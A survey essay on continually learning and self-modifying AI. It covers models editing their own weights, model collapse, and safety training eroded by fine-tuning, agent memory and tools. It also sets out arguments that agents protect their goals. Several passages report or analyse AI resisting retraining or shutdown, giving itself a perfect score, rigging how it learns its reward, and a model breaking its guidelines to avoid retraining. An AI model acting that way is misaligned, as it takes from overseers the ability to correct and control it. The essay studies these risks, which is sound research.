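The best edit simply raised the time-step bias. According to the model's explanation, this makes a layer's running memory fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose. The edit therefore seems to have helped the model finish answers it could already reach, rather than teaching it any mathematics. All 490 problems were mathematics, so they don't show how the edit affected other abilities.

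The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions. In three, its own tests had rejected everything it tried, and in the other two it gave up its edit after the check on reserved problems. This is encouraging, but the check was much better at filtering out useless edits than at ranking good ones. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result on the reserved problems, yet one edit gained half a point on new problems and the other 6.6. (The check also cut answers off at a quarter of the length allowed in the final evaluation.)

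Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use never fell over the eight sessions, rising from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and then 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last one. The check compared each edit with the original model, not with the version in use, so accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3% if session 8 had come before session 2. The three edits would produce a rising sequence one time in six if their order were random.

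So this system does not yet improve itself step by step, which would require making each edit to weights that earlier edits had already changed. The gains from repeated edits might not add up, because the successful edits all targeted the same failure, and small losses of other abilities could accumulate unnoticed.

### Repairing a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues also gave the model a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one table of weights with random noise, and the copy then solved no problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupt.

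The undamaged model did the reasoning and used tools to inspect the damaged copy. After some failed attempts, it divided the largest weight in each of many tables by that table's typical weight. The ratio was 1,397 for one table in layer 30 and at most 162 elsewhere. The model then capped extreme weights in that table and 19 others. The copy's accuracy on 200 new problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On six sets of image problems not used in the repair, its accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

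The model diagnosed the fault better than it repaired it. When the researchers applied only its change to layer 30, accuracy reached 55.0%, so its precautionary changes to the other tables did harm. The fault was also unusually easy to spot, because the researchers had to use extreme noise to break the copy. Noise less than a third as strong had barely affected accuracy. A subtle fault that harms a model without leaving an outlier would be much harder to find this way.

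Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits, and almost all its code failed. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to their weights. After each edit, the 4-billion model solved none of the problems in its own tests, and it withdrew all its edits at the end of the session. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not have detected a loss.

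Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, but they analysed only one session of each kind for each smaller model. The 27-billion-parameter model did not improve itself either in its one session on its own weights with the same token limit, though it rightly withdrew.

### When a model trains on its own judgements

SEAL and the self-editing model both learned from problems with known answers. Most new experience doesn't come with answers to check against, so one option is to let the model judge itself. The main objection is that it will reinforce its own mistakes.

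Some methods reward a model for giving the answer it gives most often. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. It answers correctly 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, so its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its majority answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time, and further training of the same kind can't correct them.

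Zweiger and colleagues argue that methods of this kind are limited by the model's ability to evaluate its own answers. The review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that gains from self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answers, often level off within a few rounds. Flawed reflection can also strengthen a wrong belief.

A model can also deteriorate by learning from text that an earlier model wrote, even if it doesn't judge anything. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output has little in common with the original data.

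The simplest cause is chance. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a text, and a model that has learned these frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 words to train its successor. The probability that the word never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A successor that estimates frequencies by counting would then give the word a probability of zero, and no later generation could recover it. Errors also come from models too simple to represent the data and from imperfect training, and all three kinds of error can compound from one generation to the next.

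Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice between 20 equally likely words. When the researchers kept none of the original data, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. Given the start of a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

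The setup probably made the decline worse. The models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, which discards unusual text from the start. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that collapse comes from throwing old data away. They compared replacing the previous dataset with each generation's text to adding that text to all earlier data, including the original data.

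For a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the expected error after n generations has an exact formula:

error if data are replaced = c × n

error if data accumulate = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

Here c = σ²d / (T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of examples per generation. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, c is 0.1. After ten generations, the error is 1.0 if data are replaced and about 0.155 if they accumulate. The sum for accumulated data never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the process runs, because generation i supplies only 1/i of the data and squaring the error reduces the effect of its noise to 1/i².

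In experiments with language models of 9 million to 125 million weights, loss also rose from one generation to the next when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but not when the stories accumulated. Models trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic dataset still got worse, though more slowly, so dataset size alone did not explain the difference. In one type of image generator, however, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

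*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that many studies have found the same benefit from keeping the original data. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and adds that each round may need fresh real data.

Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays below some limit, even though the error in their formula can end up 64% higher than the first model's. Someone who expects each generation to be as good as one trained on real data would call that a failure.

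*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that, in simple models, the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. Common knowledge should therefore survive many generations of training, while something mentioned only once or twice could be lost almost immediately.

Model collapse could also affect self-generated replay. Over a long series of tasks, each frozen copy of the model would have learned its oldest skills from examples written by the previous copy, as in the collapse experiments. Marek and colleagues used only four tasks, too few to show whether this becomes a problem.

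I think keeping the original data is a good defence against collapse, but it is not enough for durable learning. Data from last winter can stop a flu model from forgetting that winter's symptoms, but neither those data nor text the model generates from what it already knows will contain anything about a virus that has mutated since.

### What an outside check protects

The collapse experiments also had no selection step, so every generated text went into the next training set, however bad it was. SEAL trained on its own text too, but kept only the self-edits that led to correct answers on questions written by people. The self-editing model could discard an edit that failed on problems with known solutions. Both systems used information from outside the model to select which changes to keep.

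Such a check protects only what it measures. SEAL's reward didn't include earlier passages, and the model gradually forgot them. The 9-billion-weight model had correct answers to test against, but it chose problems that could not reveal the damage it was doing. A system is therefore safer if it can't choose the test and gets few attempts at it, since with enough attempts a useless edit will eventually pass by luck.

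Fan and colleagues want a stronger safeguard for releasing new versions. They recommend evaluating every new version a model makes of itself for safety as well as task performance, and having a person confirm it before anyone uses it.

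## Loss of safety training as a system keeps learning

Checking every new version for safety makes sense only if an update can weaken safety training when nobody intends it to. The argument that this can happen runs as follows:

1. A model's weights hold its safety training, and later updates change the same weights.
2. Ordinary updates tend to weaken that training, even when the new data are harmless.
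3. Nothing in the stream of new data has to restore it.
4. So a system that keeps learning can lose its safety training without an attacker.

The argument holds up well for fine-tuning on example answers and less well for reinforcement learning. It also doesn't account for agents whose weights never change, which can become less safe too.

### How updates reach safety training

Safety training seems to occupy a small part of a model. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) cite evidence that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, teaching the model to open with a refusal. To look for a similar concentration in the weights, they calculated the Fisher information for each layer of an adapter, using 500 examples of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. On average, about eight directions accounted for 90% of the information. For a random sample of other training data,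 it was spread almost evenly.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, such as law or medicine, still affects the few directions that matter for safety. In this theory, the first steps hardly touch those directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss bends later steps towards them.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is u + uv, and it behaves safely only while the weight v stays at 0. Both weights start at 0, the correct output for the new task is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The slope of the loss with respect to v is −(1 − output) × u, which is zero at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises u to 0.1 and leaves v at 0. The slope for v is then −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09, so the second step moves v to 0.009. A developer who checked only the first step would wrongly conclude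 that the task has no effect on safety.

### Harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened models' safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. Later work tested the effect of continued fine-tuning.

Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples each from medicine, law, code, finance and science, in that order. Their safety score is the average of three percentages: refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias. The safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, then to 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9 after the later subjects. Over the first three subjects, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 46.1 to 44.8, so an update gate that tested only general ability might well have passed every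 version. Changing the order of those three subjects made little difference.

Lost refusals can't explain the whole decline. The three percentages initially averaged 91.4, and if refusals alone had dropped from 100% to zero, the average would still have been 58.1. Truthfulness or bias must also have got worse.

Some harmless examples may do more damage than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, calculated the size of the gradient for each example in a set of 15,000 harmless instructions, then fine-tuned models on different fifths of the set. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards:

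| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients tended to have very short answers, unlike the long ones these chat models normally give. Training on them also moved the models closer to their state before safety training. Bach and colleagues connect this to a theory by Ji and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models revert towards their initial training because it used far more data than fine-tuning did.

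*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) disputes that a few bad examples cause the loss of safety training. In its experiments, random examples, examples with the largest gradients and examples with the smallest gradients all damaged safety to a similar degree. It suggests that the model still represents what is harmful, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn this into a refusal. If so, some lost safety training resembles the invented facts that a model partly retained but could no longer use.

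This disagreement matters to a developer who hopes to filter the training data, but less to the argument, because even the medium-gradient examples made both of Bach and colleagues' models less safe.

### Is reinforcement learning an exception?

*RL's Razor* suggests that reinforcement learning would do less damage than supervised fine-tuning, since it tends to keep a model close to where it started. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harmful prompts from five datasets before and after training on mathematics or code. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by 24.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers lowered it by 3.2 points.

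They also offer a theoretical explanation, which uses the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty. If w is the multiplier in that formula, exp(reward / β), and s is the safety of an answer, then for any one prompt:

change in average safety = covariance of s and w / average of w

Both quantities on the right use the old model's probabilities. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If refusing and complying earn the same reward, w is constant, the covariance is zero, and the refusal rate doesn't change. If the reward is mistakenly set to 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, with β = 0.5, then w is 7.39 for complying and 1 for refusing. The refusal rate falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39), or 55%.

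However, the formula treats each prompt separately. In a real network, training on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses to respond to harmful requests. The theory assumes this effect doesn't exist, even though it is the problem the argument starts from, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

The results for individual models are less reassuring than the average suggests. Three of the six models trained by reinforcement learning began as base models, which had little safety training to lose. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did have safety training, and its share of harmful answers on the largest dataset (1,000 prompts) rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. Two versions trained with supervised fine-tuning reached 27.5% and 50.3%, but other teams had trained them on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

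*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer decline in safety. The researchers tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks it sets itself. Every one was less safe than the model it started from. When the researchers ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested safety every 10, safety declined gradually. Reinforcement learning probably does less damage than supervised fine-tuning on other people's answers, but it doesn't guarantee that safety training survives.

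### Agents with frozen weights

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that unintentionally leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. They studied how it can arise from changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

The clearest result on memory came from a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

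In the workflow test, software optimised an agent's steps for coding tasks over 20 rounds, and the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them in a way that favoured detail. A more detailed answer to a request for malware can be more harmful.

Changes in memory can also be abrupt. A simulated customer service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 it associated refunds with good ratings, and its safety had collapsed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which agents save highly rated interactions and retrieve them when a new request looks similar.

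The tool tests found serious weaknesses, but they provide less evidence that the agents lost safety training, because the researchers had no earlier, safer version of the agents to compare them with. Eight models each created a tool for one task and reused it in a second, where a flaw could do damage. On average, 65.5% of these runs were unsafe. In another test, the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of code packages with hidden malicious code.

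Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, isolated the effect of memory more carefully. Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks. As a control, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. These were the shares of harmful web tasks that succeeded:

| Model | No memory | With memory | Extra instructions |
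|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

A longer prompt therefore doesn't explain the decline. The memories described how to complete tasks but never when to stop, and retrieving more of them made the agents less safe. Some of the change, however, reflects greater competence. In some cases that had turned unsafe, the researchers found that memory had just fixed the format of the agent's output, so that it could finish a task it had previously failed. This was the main cause in 39% of Claude's cases on household tasks, but only 9% on web tasks.

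The agents did not recover as they gained experience. The success rate of harmful tasks rose early and stayed high, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. This supports the claim that new data does not necessarily restore what an agent has lost. But real agents also receive harmful requests. When Zhao and colleagues let agents remember refusing such requests, safety declined less, though the agents also began to refuse harmless ones.

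Newer models have the same problem. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The agents first worked on tasks with feedback and could change their instructions, memory procedures or tools. They then worked on new tasks without being able to make further changes. The earlier changes raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but they also raised the failure rate on safety tests from 0% to 43.9%.

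That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tasks that the unchanged agent handled safely and the changed one did not. Across all the tasks they tried, the failure rates were 32% and 24%. This is a fairer comparison, though the search still favoured tasks that the changed agents failed.

Changes to tools caused failures most often, in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if the caller asked, when it should have removed them by default.

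The argument's opening premise is therefore too narrow. An agent's behaviour depends on its weights and on everything it reads, and new memories can outweigh safety training that is still intact. This kind of loss should be easier to undo, since a developer can delete the memories to restore the earlier agent.

### Learning from users

User feedback is the most obvious source of new training data for a deployed system. It can weaken safety training, because users may reward behaviour that the training was meant to prevent.

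Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known early failure. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Its learning signal was what users said, and some of them sent it racist and abusive messages. Tay posted similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay would also repeat text on command, so it's unclear how much of the abuse it had learned. People also set out to corrupt it, so Tay doesn't show that a system can lose safe behaviour without an attacker.

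OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a better example. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

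OpenAI's automated tests of the new version of GPT‑4o looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of the 27th, and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

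This was a single large update, not continual learning. But the feedback came from ordinary users who were not trying to damage the model, and more of the same feedback would not have fixed the problem.

Cursor has gone furthest in training on live feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a system that handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Cursor's later system, Composer, learns from a wider range of reactions. Flaws in how Cursor turned those reactions into rewards led Composer to make broken tool calls deliberately and to ask too many clarifying questions.

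Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it easier for a model to exploit its reward, since any part of the product can contain a flaw, but harder to get away with it. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but if it cheats during live training, programmers who need working code will complain.

That is a good argument about failures that users notice and dislike, but users can also like a fault, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Refusals are an even harder case, because someone who asks for malware and is refused will probably react badly, so a reward based on user reactions could train the model to comply. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether Composer's refusals have changed. They expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, which would also give Cursor fewer chances to notice a problem.

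### Lost refusals and changed aims

A model that has lost its refusals helps with harmful requests it would once have turned down. This differs from a change in the model's aims, which makes it behave badly even when nobody has asked for anything harmful, so tests for one problem can miss the other. "Aims" here means a broad pattern of behaviour, and the model need not have a stable goal.

The main evidence of changed aims is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour well beyond that task. After Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about subjects such as power and harm. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), such models can still refuse direct requests for harm. Later researchers produced the same effect by training Qwen,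 Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. An adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, was enough to produce it.

The effect is uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal signals before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly reduced broad misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow task equally well.

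Insecure code and bad medical advice are harmful data, so these experiments don't show that harmless updates change a model's aims. But harmful examples can enter a data stream without an attacker. A coding assistant that learns from accepted suggestions will learn from some insecure code, because users often can't see the flaw. These experiments didn't test whether a small share of honest mistakes among many good examples would cause emergent misalignment. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening, so filtering may not remove every harmful example.

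The other cases include both kinds of change. The coding agent with a memory of useful strategies refused less often. GPT-4o became sycophantic toward ordinary users, which a test of harmful requests would not have revealed. One computer-use agent in Shao and colleagues' study changed in both ways after training on its own failures. It carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

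### What protection achieves and costs

Guo, Wu and Yiu compared several remedies on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last column gives average performance on the medical, legal and coding tasks:

| Method | Safety after 3 subjects | Safety after 5 subjects | New tasks after 3 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 24.9 | 62.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | Not reported | 59.4 |
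| Mixing in 10% safety data | 64.8 | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad (removes conflicting gradients) | 67.4 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 81.6 | 61.4 |

Replay reduced the loss of safety training with little downside, but a large loss remained. This is surprising because small amounts of replay have almost eliminated forgetting in other experiments. One possible reason is that the safety examples came from a public dataset. Marek and colleagues found that replay works much better when the model learns to match its own earlier predictions than when it learns text written by others.

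SafeAnchor combines several kinds of protection:

1. Find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safety.
2. Remove most of each gradient step's movement along those directions.
3. Penalise changes in the model's predictions on safety examples, measured by KL divergence.
4. After each subject, test the model on 200 harmful prompts. If refusals have fallen by more than 5%, train it for another 200 steps on a mixture that includes safety data.
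5. Update the list of safety directions before the next subject.

Restricting the direction of movement produced most of the safety gain. On its own, a strict version raised the safety score after three subjects from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the score on the new tasks by 4.4 points. A looser version raised the safety score to 82.4 and lowered the new-task score by 1.9 points. The KL penalty then added 1.3 points to the safety score, and the repair step added 1.5. The restriction made each training step about 18% slower.

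SafeAnchor still lost about 2 points per subject, and at that rate it would lose about 40 over twenty subjects. Its KL penalty compares each version only with the one before it, so it cannot reverse earlier losses. Each update can also protect more directions, so a long sequence could leave none free for new learning, though this did not happen within five subjects. The experiments used two models with about 7 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues expect the underlying problem to be worse in larger models.

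Selecting which examples to train on can reduce the loss of safety training without adding safety examples. Over a sequence of four tasks, Bach and colleagues reduced the success rate of harmful requests on Qwen3-4B from 16.6% to 6.0% by training only on the 20% of examples with medium gradients. Training on a random 20% reduced it to 11.8%, so a large part of the benefit came from using less data. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients reduced it further, to 3.0%, but performance on the new tasks was 1.8 points lower than with medium gradients.

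Attempts to restore safety afterwards have had mixed results. When Shao and colleagues gave an Absolute-Zero model a short round of safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules worked better and needed no training. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, but it had originally been 99.4%.

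For agents that write their own skills, a developer can also check each skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent reuses it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) reports that such checks stopped unsafe skills from spreading, and one version of the checks kept the agents nearly as useful as without them.

Most of these remedies target refusals, and SafeAnchor's repair step starts only when refusals fall. A model with emergent misalignment could keep refusing and never trigger it. Monitoring an agent's reasoning can catch a wider range of problems. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning and stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs, but it also wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault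 is in the tool's code. For those failures, the developer has to inspect the tool and its output.

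## Systems with an influence over how they are changed

An agent that writes its own tools and memories already influences how it changes. With more influence, it could also refuse or steer updates. The common prediction that a capable system would protect its goals from change rests on premises that today's language models only partly meet. There is stronger evidence that a system can distort its own training without resisting anyone.

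### Why an agent might protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the best-known argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and presented it at a conference in March 2008. In outline, it goes like this:

1. An agent has a goal and takes the actions that it expects to achieve that goal best.
2. Changing itself is one of its possible actions, and it can predict what a changed version would do.
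3. It judges those predictions by the goal it has now.
4. A version with a different goal would usually do less for the present goal.
5. So the agent will avoid changing its goal and will resist other people's attempts to change it.

A thought experiment in *Preference stability* makes this intuitive. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He knows what the pill does and expects he would kill people after taking it. He refuses because that would be terrible by his current values.

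If Gandhi didn't know what the pill did, he might take it. He might also take it if he judged the future by the values he would have afterwards, because by those values he would be content with his murders. The argument therefore needs both the second and third premises.

The first four steps explain only why an agent would leave its own goal alone. To resist people who try to change that goal, it also needs a way to stop them that sets the goal back less than the change would. Omohundro expects a powerful system to find one. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that tries to stop people from unplugging it because it can't play chess without power. He also thinks blocking such a system's access to its own code is a hopeless way to keep it from modifying itself, because if a modification served its goal, it would treat the barrier as another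 problem to solve.

Omohundro allows a few exceptions. An agent might delete part of a very long description of its goal to save storage, if it never expects to need that part. It might add a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals to deter them from harming it. The oddest case is a goal about the goal itself, such as wanting the stored goal to have the value zero.

Some philosophers reject the argument altogether. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can drop its goal without being irrational. In their view, the relevant kind of rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never neglects a goal that it has at the time.

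The objection may be right about rationality, but Omohundro's conclusion doesn't require that dropping a goal be irrational. A program that ranks actions by how well they serve its present goal will usually rank dropping that goal low. The objection does show that the conclusion depends on how a system makes its choices, and that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Which agents keep their goals

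Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, equals this reward. Then it finds a bug that lets it replace the utility function with one that always returns 1.

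The agent picks the action with the highest expected total:

total = u1 + γ × u2 + γ² × u3 + ...

Here u1 is the utility of the current step, u2 that of the next, and so on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.5 per step at chess. A constant utility of u per step adds up to 10u, so playing on as before is worth 5. If the agent replaces its utility function, all moves will then seem equally good to it. Suppose it plays carelessly after that and averages a reward of 0.1.

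Whether it makes the change depends on how it predicts and judges its own future:

| Agent | Expects its future self to act on | Judges the future by | Value of playing on | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Either the old or the new policy | The new utility function | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The old policy | The old utility function | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The new policy | The old utility function | 5 | 1.4 |

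The realistic agent's 1.4 is the sum of 0.5 for the current move, which the change comes too late to affect, and 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9 for all later moves.

The hedonistic agent makes the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for such an agent to give itself a perfect score. At worst, its only remaining goal would be to survive so that it keeps that score, which could make it hard to stop.

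The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, because it doesn't expect it to affect its behaviour. It might damage itself by accident. A developer can easily build such an agent by assuming that the agent's actions affect only the outside world.

Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. If its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions by the original utility function. It can still rewrite its code to run faster. Gandhi is a realistic agent because he predicts what he would do after taking the pill and judges it by his present values.

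The proof assumes a perfect optimiser, and it covers changes to the utility function but not to the evidence that goes into it. A realistic agent might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program to get a high reward without winning.

The realistic agent would also be a poor basis for durable learning. If its designers want its utility function to change as it learns what people value, the agent has a reason to switch this learning off, because a later version with a revised function would do worse by its present one. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility. And if the designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake.

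### Do language models meet the premises?

The training program computes a language model's updates, and the model influences them only through its outputs. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as self-modification because the learning rule stays the same. Agents with access to training tools can change themselves more directly. Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights, though only because the researchers had asked it to.

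It is also unclear whether language models have the kind of goals Omohundro had in mind. The same model can play a ruthless negotiator in one conversation and a patient tutor in the next. According to *Will AI be able to rethink its goals*, models can discuss and weigh different goals fluently but don't yet start to deliberate about matters unrelated to their task. Training can still give a model persistent tendencies, such as refusing to write malware, and these might affect its behavior in some of the ways a goal would.

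The premise about prediction looks weakest. Gandhi knows what his pill does, but nothing suggests that Llama-2-7B-Chat could have predicted that training on medicine and law would weaken its refusals, and models' judgements of their own knowledge often get worse after fine-tuning. *Preference stability* similarly allows that less advanced agents may want to preserve their goals without knowing which changes would do so.

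It is also unclear what the agent would be preserving. Gorbachev, in *Compound Agents Agenda* (November 2026), points out that a language model's capabilities lie mostly in its weights, but this does not settle what the agent's "self" is. It could be the weights, a single running copy, or the character the model plays. An agent that identified with its weights would have a reason to oppose fine-tuning, while one that identified with its character might welcome fine-tuning that made the character more robust.

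*Persona self replication experiment* is an example of the latter. The researchers took an "awakened" character from online communities and fine-tuned GPT-4o to support it. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the character then directed the fine-tuning of an ordinary GPT-4o and of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Both took on its identity. This is evidence that a character can carry over to new weights, but because the researchers set up the transfer, it isn't evidence that characters try to do so unprompted.

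Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they expect to be retrained. For example, *What happens when a model thinks it is AGI* describes a fine-tuned model that broke its safety guidelines to avoid retraining.

Current models therefore meet the premises unevenly. They could meet them more fully as developers give agents longer tasks, better knowledge of their own training, and tools to change that training.

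### Learning a goal while pursuing it

A system can interfere with its own training even if it has no settled goal to defend. Developers often find it hard to write a reward function, the rule that scores what an agent does, so they have the system learn one from people's feedback. If the agent finishes learning the reward function before it starts to act on it, its actions can't affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it.

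In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The child knows how likely each parent is to give each answer.

The process is riggable if the average of the reward functions the child might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, depends on what the child does. Otherwise it is unriggable. A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the world determine the right reward function in advance and the child's question only reveals it.

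| What the parents would answer | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with even odds of either career | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Each has even odds of either career, independently | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

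In the last case, the child isn't really learning anything. It picks its own goal by picking a parent, and it picks the mother because banking is worth more.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, there are even odds that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

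Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose that asking the mother costs the child 1 point, whichever career is right:

| The child asks | Reward if banking is right | Reward if medicine is right | What the child learns | Reward it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banking is right | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Medicine is right | 1 |

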